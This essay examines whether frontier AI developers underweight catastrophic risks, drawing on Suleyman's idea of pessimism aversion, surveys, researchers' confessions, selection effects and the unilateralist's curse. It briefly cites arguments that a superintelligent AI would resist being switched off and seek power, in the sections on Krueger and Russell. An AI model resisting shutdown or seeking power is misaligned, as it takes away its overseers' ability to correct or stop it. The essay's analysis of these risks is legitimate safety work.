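# Whether AI developers systematically underweight downside risks: pessimism aversion and its evidence

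## What it would mean for developers to underweight the risks

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI, coined the term "pessimism aversion". He and his co-author, Bhaskar, define it in the glossary of *The Coming Wave* (2023) as the tendency of people, and elites in particular, "to ignore, downplay, or reject narratives they see as overly negative". They class it as a variant of optimism bias, which means expecting better outcomes than the evidence warrants, and they think it influences much of the debate in technology circles.

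The charge that AI developers underweight risks is serious because the systems they are building could cause great harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The dangers that Suleyman and Bhaskar list include AI-driven cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. Other writers worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. All of these are downside risks, a term that covers both the chance of a harmful outcome and its severity. It is hard to tell whether developers give these risks too little weight, partly because "too little weight" can mean several things and partly because nobody knows the right weight.

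The glossary definition describes people rejecting a story they see as overly negative, and they may be right, since some stories are. Only the added remark about optimism bias makes this reaction a mistake. Elsewhere in the book, Suleyman is blunter and calls the "pessimism-aversion trap" a misguided analysis that grows out of fear. He is therefore making a psychological claim, that people turn away from such stories, and a factual one, that things are worse than those people suppose. Someone could prove the psychological claim without settling the factual one.

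### Who the developers are

Most surveys of "AI researchers" reach academics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had published AI papers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Few academics have a say in whether a frontier model goes on sale. The staff of frontier developers are fewer and harder to survey. Their executives decide whether to release a model, but the evidence of what they think is mostly their public statements.

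Researchers at frontier companies and academics can differ sharply in how much thought they give to a risk. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and build more capable successors. Every interviewee then working at a frontier company said that people there regularly discussed the subject, and one added that the leaders bring up the worries unprompted. Academics more often admitted that they had given it little thought. One doctoral student said that anyone who raises such scenarios in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

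That is close to the opposite of what one would expect from Suleyman's account. The sample is small and includes only people who agreed to be interviewed, out of 182 invited, and talking about a danger is very different from weighing it properly. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply a finding from a university survey to company leaders.

Views of the risks also vary with the kind of work people do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports how strongly experts agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. Frontier developers employ both safety researchers and engineers, so views are likely to differ even within one developer's staff.

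*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects remarks by AI executives about the risks. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It is hard to say that these executives are ignoring the subject, whatever may be wrong with how their companies behave.

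### Four ways to give a risk too little weight

The simplest way to underweight a risk is to underestimate its probability. For example, an engineer might think there is a 1% chance that a new model will help someone make a biological weapon when the evidence supports 10%.

A developer may also have no estimate of a risk because it never properly considers the risk. Psychologists call this information avoidance, which *Developing a framework for understanding health information behavior change* defines, in the usual way, as behaviour meant to prevent or delay getting information that is available but possibly unwanted. It is common in medicine. In one study that the paper cites, 21% of college women chose not to learn their risk of breast cancer. *Improving Financial Management via Contemplation* applies to personal debt a proposal by Sweeny and colleagues that people avoid information when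 it threatens a belief they hold dear, would oblige them to do something they don't want to do, or makes them feel bad. A test result showing that a nearly finished model is dangerous could do all three to the team that built it. That would give the team a motive to avoid the test, though they might still run it.

A developer can also underweight a risk by judging its probability correctly but counting only part of the loss. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would be an externality, falling on people other than the one who made the decision. Suleyman and Bhaskar raise this concern when they warn of companies and states racing ahead and "taking risks that affect everyone".

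Lastly, people may believe in the danger and care about all of it, but still not speak up or act. An employee may fear losing their job, or a manager may think that objecting would achieve nothing. Suleyman complains of colleagues who accept the growing criticism of technology but "nod along without actually taking any action".

In the strict sense, pessimism aversion is a failure to face what the evidence shows, so it covers only developers who give a low estimate of the risk or avoid the subject. Suleyman uses the term more loosely, to include colleagues who agree that the danger is real and then go back to work. This makes the claim that developers are pessimism-averse nearly impossible to refute, because it counts both people who deny the danger and people who admit it but keep working. Even a low estimate isn't enough to show pessimism aversion, since an engineer can arrive at 1% through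 ignorance or poor data. The estimate has to be low because a higher one would be unwelcome. This is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion.

### Two companies, one reckless decision

The usual way to combine a probability with the size of a harm is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this product became the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines after a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety brought the usage into risk analysis. Several philosophers object that this definition omits things a risk assessment should include, but it is good enough to show why the different kinds of underweighting need separating.

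Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $20 billion and benefit nobody else, but that the evidence supports a 10% chance of the release causing an accident that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, five times the gain, so the company should not release the model.

The managers of Company A count the full harm but estimate its probability at 1%. The managers of Company B correctly estimate the probability at 10% but count only the $10 billion that their own firm would lose, a hundredth of the total.

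| | Probability believed | Loss counted | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reckoning | 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | Hold back |
| Company A | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | Release |
| Company B | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | Release |

An outsider who sees only the two releases can't tell the companies apart. If the managers of Company A were convinced that the chance is really 10%, they would stop. The managers of Company B already know that, and they would go ahead even if they were certain of the accident, because the $10 billion of damage they count is less than the $20 billion they stand to earn. To stop them, a government would have to make the company liable for more than a fifth of the damage, which would raise its expected loss above $20 billion. That law would not stop Company A, whose managers already count the full $1 trillion.

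The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Better evidence and franker discussion should help if developers resemble Company A, but if they resemble Company B, even repeated seminars on optimism bias might not change their behavior.

### Why a bias needs a benchmark

The example assumed that the evidence supports 10%. With real AI risks, nobody can look that figure up.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* (2021), explain the difficulty of detecting bias with a shooting range. One team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, which is bias, while another team's shots are widely scattered, which is noise. Seen from the back, the targets show the holes but not the bull's-eye, so an observer can still see the scatter but can't tell whether a tight cluster hit the bull's-eye.

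In ordinary life, researchers can test whether people are too optimistic by waiting to see what happens. Dawson (2023), in *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, compared the financial expectations of 36,312 people in Britain with what then happened to their finances, year by year for a decade. The comparison let Dawson identify people who repeatedly expected more than they got and measure how over-optimistic they were.

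Even when actual outcomes are known, a poor measure can show a bias that isn't there. Psychologists have often asked people to compare their own risk of some misfortune with the average person's, on a scale from −3 to +3, and have interpreted a negative average as optimism. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, apply this method to imaginary people who know their own futures perfectly. The 6% or so who will get lung cancer answer +3, and the other 94% answer −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, so the population appears optimistic even though everyone has judged their own risk correctly.

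Estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked against a record of outcomes. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a "reference class". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction through AI has no such class, and that there is no tested theory from which to deduce a figure. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried a range of candidate classes and got starting estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2070 that run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If a developer privately believes the risk is 1%, that figure is about seventeen times too low by the highest of these estimates and a hundred times too high by the lowest.

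Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends stating probabilities about AI progress on the grounds that doing so lets others check who keeps getting things right. That is a fair reason to write numbers down, but it doesn't provide the correct risk estimate needed to judge whether developers' estimates are too low.

The remaining standards are substitutes, and each has a weakness. One is to compare developers with other groups. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accurate predictions in such contests, put it at 0.38%. The AI experts were therefore more pessimistic than the superforecasters, but they were more optimistic than the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a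 Public Event* (2026), a poll at a Harvard lecture. The median answer there fell between 40% and 60% before the talk and between 60% and 80% after it. People who attend a lecture on AI and existential risk are not a neutral group, and the poll's questions differed from the tournament's. Still, the choice of comparison group largely determines whether developers appear to underweight the risks.

Even the low estimates imply a large expected loss of life. If the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is right, the expected loss is about 30 million of the roughly eight billion people alive. A developer could therefore agree with the superforecasters and still take far too few precautions.

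Another approach is to check whether developers act in line with their stated beliefs, which doesn't require knowing the true probability. If executives put the risk at 10–25%, one can ask whether their companies behave as if they believed it. A mismatch suggests that the executives are leaving out part of the loss, failing to act on what they think, or not quite meaning what they say. The check can't detect a sincere estimate that is too low, because a developer who believes the risk is 1% and acts accordingly will pass. It can also wrongly fault a developer who continues out of a sincere belief that stopping alone would give the lead to a more careless rival.

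Another standard is how developers respond to new evidence. A developer who raises a risk estimate a little after a bad test result but lowers it a lot after an equally informative good one is biased towards reassuring conclusions, whatever the true risk is. The asymmetry matters because someone who doesn't respond to evidence in either direction is stubborn rather than optimistic. Of the four standards, this one comes closest to the psychological half of Suleyman's charge. In practice, people disagree about how much a given result should change an estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that much evidence exists that could change estimates of extinction risk at all.

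The remaining standard is accuracy on related events whose outcomes become known, such as how soon AI systems pass a test or whether a predicted kind of misuse appears. Researchers can measure calibration on these events, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It is less clear what accuracy on these events implies about forecasts of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a good record on elections would not make anyone trust a forecaster's date for an alien landing. A run of misjudged AI milestones is more relevant to AI dangers than an election record is to alien landings, though how much more is a matter of opinion.

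### What "systematic" adds

Developers *systematically* underweight risk if their errors tend to be in the same direction across people and cases. One developer misjudging one risk is very little evidence of this. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* (2021), Sibony uses a kitchen renovation to distinguish noise from bias. Everyone asked will name a different finishing date, and that variation is noise. Bias is the average amount by which the estimates fall short, since nearly everyone will name a date that is too early.

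Experts' estimates of AI risk are noisy. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, so many of them must be badly wrong, but the spread doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. Noise can do damage even without bias. If several companies can each release a dangerous system, the one whose managers happen to have the lowest estimate will tend to go first, and the industry will look optimistic even if the average estimate is sound.

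The errors also have to be in the same direction across risks. Developers who give too little weight to fraud and too much to extinction have their priorities wrong, which is a different problem from pessimism aversion.

Who joins or leaves a group can also skew its estimates of risk, even if no one in it reasons badly. This is called a selection effect. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed at frontier companies said that "deep believers" in AI tend to leave universities for those companies. It isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers estimates of risk. Believers may expect great benefits, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that someone who thinks a technology is immensely powerful can rationally think it is immensely dangerous, and they suspect that selection raises estimates of extinction risk.

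### Three views and how to tell them apart

The first view, Suleyman's, is that developers avoid thinking about the dangers because doing so is unpleasant. The second is that they recognize the dangers but proceed because of competition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes companies that worry about catastrophe but race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem, where each would do better if all held back, but none gains by holding back alone. The third is that developers judge the risks about right, or even exaggerate them.

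Public statements of alarm count against the view that developers avoid facing the risks, but they don't show whether developers are driven by competition or exaggerating. An executive who puts the risk at 20% may be sincere but feel unable to slow down while rivals continue, or may have found that a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. Evidence that is harder to fake would be more telling. If developers avoid facing the risks, their private estimates should be lower than those of informed outsiders, bad results should change their estimates less than good ones do, and their old forecasts should have missed harms that later occurred. If competition drives them, their estimates can be as high as anyone's, and they should slow down once the same rules bind their rivals. If they exaggerate, the harms they predicted should have arrived late, been smaller than predicted, or not occurred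 at all.

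## The view that the builders of AI avoid bad news about it

Suleyman traces the idea of pessimism aversion to two meetings, which he and Bhaskar describe in the first chapter of *The Coming Wave*. One took place in a boardroom on the American West Coast, a few years after he co-founded DeepMind. He presented slides on the long-term effects of AI to about a dozen of the industry's most influential founders, chief executives and technologists. He told them that AI might lead to massive invasions of privacy, a flood of misinformation and new cyberweapons, and that over the next few decades it would take over much of the routine mental work that people do for a living. His last slide was a still from *The Simpsons* of townspeople marching with clubs and torches, and he told his audience that "the pitchforks are coming" for them.

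They stared at him blankly and then objected that the economic indicators showed no sign that he was right. They said AI would create new demand and so new jobs, and would make people more productive. They accepted that there might be some risks, but nothing too bad.

The other meeting was a seminar on technological risks at a well-known university, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor explained that machines for making DNA now cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars, and that someone with graduate training in biology could soon use one to make a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. The professor said that one person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The listeners squirmed and coughed. They said that such diseases must be hard to create and that someone must be able to lock down the databases. Suleyman was shaken but said nothing, and that evening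 he went to dinner with the others and chatted as usual. The talk bothered him for months. He came to call the reaction he had seen in the room and in himself "pessimism aversion".

These stories are weak evidence about AI developers. Both are Suleyman's recollections, published years later to illustrate his thesis. Neither audience was made up specifically of AI researchers. Suleyman was the only person in the boardroom who was certainly building advanced AI, and he was the one giving the warning. At the seminar, the danger was biological, and he kept quiet.

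The objections don't prove much either. The point about new jobs is standard in economics, and Suleyman himself had told the boardroom that in the past new jobs appeared as old ones vanished. The repeated "surely" at the seminar sounds more like wishful thinking, although some of the people there may have known more about making viruses than Suleyman did.

### Fear, power and nodding along

Suleyman generalizes from these experiences. He describes pessimism aversion as an emotional reaction, "an ingrained gut refusal" to accept that things could go badly wrong. He says it tends to come from people in secure and powerful positions, who can cope with superficial change but not with a real challenge to their world order, and that it lets them agree with critics of technology while doing nothing.

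The main evidence that the reaction is emotional is the squirming, along with Suleyman's own unease. But people can be upset by a claim and still have good grounds for doubting it. It would be stronger evidence that emotion caused the doubt if the same people accepted an equally thin argument for good news, and neither meeting offered that comparison. Psychologists have tried to make it in the laboratory, and some have built a questionnaire based on Suleyman's idea, as discussed later in this report.

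The claim about elites is weaker, and Suleyman undercuts it himself when he writes that "pretty much everyone" has some version of the reaction and calls it almost physiological. He would need to show that powerful people are more prone to it than others, which would require giving the same talk to other groups, such as nurses or bus drivers. He has spent his career among powerful people, so naturally he has noticed it in them. Still, when powerful people look away from a danger, it matters more because they make the decisions, even if they are no more prone to doing so than anyone else.

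People who agree with a warning and do nothing may have several reasons, and Suleyman gives one that doesn't fit his theory. He says that people who face the danger squarely risk being so crippled by fear and outrage that "everything feels futile". Someone in that state has accepted the bad news and given up, which is nearly the opposite of refusing to believe it.

### Researchers on their own silence

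The AI researcher David Krueger gives an explanation that relies much less on fear. In *Facing AI extinction*, a short New Scientist piece from April 2023, he recalls that before 2012 he already knew the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying. Ten years in the field persuaded him that the main reasons were "actually cultural and historical". After several cycles of hype and disappointment, most AI researchers had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and worked on narrower problems such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments either.

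If that is right, many researchers hadn't really heard the bad news, so they had no chance to find it unpleasant. They would still be underweighting the risk, but not through motivated reasoning, and explaining the arguments to them would be a fairly easy remedy. One would also expect researchers to discuss the risk more as the subject became respectable. At frontier companies they seem to have done so, judging by the interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025.

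Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, describes something like Suleyman's trap in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and followed its argument that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. He then went on with his research, "somehow looking the other way". Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries off. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

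Bengio thinks self-image explains much of this avoidance. Researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work. The idea that their work might be greatly destructive is painful, so they dismiss it or take comfort in "reassuring arguments".

By October 2026, Bengio judged the same years more harshly. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he says that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he had to believe to keep doing work he loved. He addresses the letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He grants that they have real reasons to stay at frontier companies, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work there is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and he asks those who put safety first to leave, quoting Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned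 from Anthropic.

A confession like this is better evidence than an accusation, since few people enjoy admitting that they fooled themselves. But Bengio's story can also be read more kindly. He thought human-level AI was remote because the systems of the time were weak, and he changed his mind within months of seeing a much better one, which is roughly what someone who follows the evidence would do. People are also unreliable witnesses to their own past motives, and someone who has changed their mind may remember honest doubt as cowardice. The sample is skewed too, because a researcher who looked hard at the danger and found it small has no change of mind to write about. Bengio's own diagnosis is best supported by the fact that he looked for ChatGPT's failures first, although scientists normally test new systems for errors anyway.

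The 2023 essay also contains a rival explanation, in a story about two physicists. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. A scientist trained, like Fermi, to be cautious about making claims will play down an unproven danger even without being afraid of it.

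### Russell's catalogue of denials

Russell illustrates the field's attitude with a story in *Human Compatible*. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, an alien civilization emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an out-of-office reply.

His evidence is a collection of reasons AI researchers and others give for not worrying. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article Russell drew from the book, calls them "various forms of denial". Some barely need an answer, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. The most common argument among researchers is that people can always switch the machine off. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine would foresee this and prevent it, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Andrew Ng, a well-known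 AI researcher, compared the worry to fretting about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell answers that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution.

Other arguments in the catalogue criticize the people who worry about AI instead of addressing their concerns. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, likened these people to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars. Russell asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity", to make the point that working on a technology's risks does not mean opposing it.

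Russell mostly answers these arguments well, but a bad argument doesn't prove a bad motive. People say careless things at conferences, even when defending true conclusions. Some of the people he criticises don't build AI, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the magazine editor Kevin Kelly. His strongest evidence is a report on the future of AI by a group called AI100, which said that a race of superhuman robots was probably not "even possible". To Russell's knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said in public that their field's long-term goal was out of reach. They said it during a period of rapid progress and offered no argument. He compares them to cancer biologists who announce that they always knew there would never be a cure.

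It does look odd for researchers to disown their ambition just when critics begin to take it seriously, though the sentence in the report contrasts real AI with the movies and may have a narrower meaning than Russell gives it. Russell suspects "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field when outsiders seem to be attacking it. This motive is slightly different from the one Suleyman describes, because a researcher can defend colleagues without being frightened of the future. Tribalism should also weaken when the warnings come from the field's own leaders, as many now do.

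### Why engineers would build something that kills them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. This raises the awkward question of why anyone would build it if the builders would die too.

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think money and status explain some of this behavior, but less than cynics suppose. Engineers have often hurt themselves with things they believed in. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own project to go more smoothly than such projects usually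 do. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' letters about the retaining walls, and puts the chance of trouble at 20% at worst. On this view, Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe is similarly optimistic for a first attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares give their best historical case in a footnote. From the 1950s, and for more than two decades, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients. Then anaesthetists adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut deaths about a hundredfold. The scholars Hyman and Silver, whom they quote, blame the delay on anaesthetists having grown used to a death rate that looked excellent beside the rest of medicine, rather than on a lack of information. So a skilled and well-meaning profession can underweight a risk for decades even when no one is too scared to look at it. But anaesthetists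 eventually found out because they could count the deaths.

Another explanation is embarrassment. Yudkowsky told Semafor that people "have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). He and Soares say that anyone who spoke seriously about extinction through AI in 2015 got puzzled looks, and that many people would do a lot to avoid such looks.

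AI executives do talk about the danger, which is a difficulty for all these explanations. Even Bengio, in a speech at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that harshly criticized the companies, said they admit their products pose catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they really expect to happen can differ. They find a "missing mood" (Bryan Caplan's phrase) in the executives' statements, because the executives smile instead of showing the grief or horror expected of someone who truly thought there was a good chance of everyone dying.

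This is a guess, as they say themselves, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. An executive who dismisses the danger is taken to be in denial, and one who admits it calmly is taken not to really believe it. But people can be calm about dangers they believe in, as surgeons are. Some people at AI companies are also openly afraid. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many of his colleagues there were "terrified" by the risks of what they were building. He names his former manager as one who sincerely puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Benton worked on safety, so he probably knew the company's most worried people best.

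Some builders have also read the case for doom and rejected it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because, they say, critics keep telling them that their work will destroy the world. They complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They may be wrong, but they don't seem to be avoiding the subject.

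### Who joins an AI company

AI companies could end up with low estimates of the risk even if all of these psychological explanations were false, simply because people who worried about the risk chose not to work there.

Suppose 1,000 researchers fall into five groups of 200, which put the risk of a catastrophe at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. Suppose also that the evidence supports their average, 10%, and that the differences between them are honest error. If the two least worried groups take jobs at AI companies and everyone else stays in universities, the companies' staff will average 4%, even though nobody has avoided bad news or changed their mind.

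Some people also join real companies because they are worried and want to make the systems safer. If the 18% group joins too, the average rises to (2 + 6 + 18) ÷ 3, or about 8.7%.

| Who works at the companies | Staff | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 1,000 | 10% |
| The two least worried groups | 400 | 4% |
| The same, plus the most worried group | 600 | 8.7% |
| The same, after half of the most worried quit | 500 | 6.8% |

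The 8.7% average combines the estimates of 400 people who think the risk is small and 200 who think it is large. If the 400 decide when to release a model, the companies will act as though the risk were 4%. A survey of only the safety staff would give an average of 18%. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes citing surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI, since those people chose to work on the subject.

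The last row of the table suggests a problem with Bengio's advice that worried staff leave. If they do, the companies' average estimate of the risk falls, and the people who remain have fewer colleagues to argue with. Bengio might answer that the worried staff weren't persuading their colleagues anyway.

There is some testimony that this sorting happens. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovarik (2025) describes a model much like the one above, in which the true risk is 10% and a company hires people who sincerely believe it is lower. Kovarik adds that nobody has to plan this, since an employer may just be choosing people who seem to fit in. An OpenAI employee replied in the comments that selective hiring was "very real". The employee guessed that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that many who care a lot get stressed and leave. The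 employee also said that the great majority of those who remain don't think of extinction as a serious possibility.

The same employee gave a more mundane reason for that, saying that for most people a job is just a job, and that they have no firmer views on the fate of humanity than the average Amazon worker has on delivery drones. This is one person's impression of one company, but it is a useful corrective to theories that assume everyone at an AI company is struggling with dread.

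Selection and motivated reasoning would produce different patterns in developers' risk estimates. If selection is at work, new recruits already have low estimates when they arrive. If motivated reasoning is at work, estimates should fall after people join, and fall most among those with the most to lose. A survey that followed the same people from university into industry could separate the two, but a single survey of staff could not. The remedies also differ. A course on optimism bias does nothing about selection, because the individuals have no bias to correct, but asking people outside the company might help.

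Yudkowsky and Soares think the filter was strictest at the start. They write that some people in 2015 did believe controlling a superintelligence would be as hard as launching a rocket, and add, "None of them founded OpenAI." But the filter can't have selected only for a low estimate of the danger, because Sam Altman made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity shortly before he co-founded the company. A founder may think the danger is great but be even more confident in their own ability to handle it. The founders of AI companies would then have been selected for self-confidence, which a survey about the risk alone would not measure.

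### The highest bidder

A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. Several bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and their guesses scatter around the true value. The highest guess wins, so the winner has probably paid too much. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests that a winner should be uneasy because nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

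Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, extend the idea to actions that affect everyone. Suppose that each of *N* people could release something whose true value to the world is *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. All of them care only about the common good. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and each goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, then the chance that at least one of them wrongly releases a harmful thing is

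*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1, one person acting alone would make the mistake about 16% of the time. With four people able to act, the chance is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. Pessimistic errors are as likely as optimistic ones, but they have no effect because a person who decides against release can't stop the others.

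AI companies are in a similar situation to the one in the model, since any of them can release a system without asking the rest. But two of the model's assumptions don't fit them. It assumes that everyone's errors are independent, whereas AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff. If their errors were identical, five companies would be no more dangerous than one. The model also leaves out self-interest, and a company that profits from a release has an extra reason to go ahead.

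The argument does not always favour the pessimists. When any single member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and good actions can be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays dead. An AI treaty that needed every country's signature would have the same problem.

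People can correct for the curse if they know about it. A sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate, because they will only win if everyone else's estimate is lower. Likewise, someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has. If the true values themselves follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should go ahead only when their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above 1. So an AI founder who has never adjusted for being unusually confident is making a mistake, though not necessarily out of fear or vanity.

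### A motive is not a refutation

Even if the critics are right that AI developers avoid bad news about it, it doesn't follow that AI is dangerous. A man may tell himself that a lump is harmless because he can't bear the alternative, and the lump may still be harmless. Inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. Suleyman needs separate evidence about the risks, and his two meetings don't provide it.

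The critics have motives too. Bengio's letter invites readers to work with organizations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded, which he says has just received commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for some twenty years, and it would be very hard for him to conclude now that there was nothing to worry about. Suleyman admits to being biased on the question of whether AI matters. Pointing to motives doesn't settle who is right, since both sides have them. Bengio asks people on both sides, including himself, to examine what lies behind their certainty.

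*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* addresses the suspicion that executives talk up the danger to attract investors. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people can learn a little from an executive's motives about how far to trust the executive, but not much about the danger itself. The same reasoning applies to their own remarks about engineers' optimism. In *Are you just pessimistic?* they insist that the arguments matter, "not someone's bias toward optimism or pessimism".

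Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics project at the University of Texas, reviewed their book in *AI Ethics*. The reviewers agree that incentives and optimism bias are driving AI researchers and executives recklessly forward, but say they are not experts and can't comfortably judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

The charge of bias still matters after people have weighed the arguments about risk on their merits. It counters one common reason for complacency, which is that the builders know the technology best and wouldn't go ahead if it were dangerous. It also affects how much people should trust the builders' reassurance, since nearly everyone is unable to check the arguments themselves.

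Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous. A neutral engineer approves 90% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones, so a model that this engineer approves has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. A second engineer, who wants good news, approves 99% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones, so a model that this engineer approves has about a 17% chance of being dangerous. The second engineer's approval is very weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't raise the chance of danger above 20%. Learning that an engineer is biased is therefore a reason to be less reassured by an approval, but not a reason to think the model is more dangerous than an average new model.

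The second engineer's objections, however, deserve more attention than the first's. The chance that a model is dangerous rises to 67% when the neutral engineer refuses to approve it, and to 83% when the engineer who wants good news refuses, because that engineer so rarely rejects a safe one. This is a reason to listen when people with careers and shares at stake say that something is wrong. Conversely, a critic who would condemn almost any model deserves the most attention when calling one safe.

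## The view that developers see the danger and proceed because of competition

Some people at AI companies, including a few who run them, say openly that their work might kill everyone, yet they keep building. They may believe what they say but continue because a rival would overtake any company that stopped, and denial is a poor explanation for their conduct.

If developers see the danger and proceed because of competition, they still underweight the risk in their decisions, though not in their beliefs. An executive can put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and run the company as though that chance were near zero, because slowing down would be expensive and, the executive thinks, would barely reduce the danger.

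The events of 2026 revealed a good deal about what developers believe. They revealed less about why developers carry on.

### A petition for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities then outrunning people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately ...".

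The signatories want a way to slow or stop AI development, but they do not ask anyone to use it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

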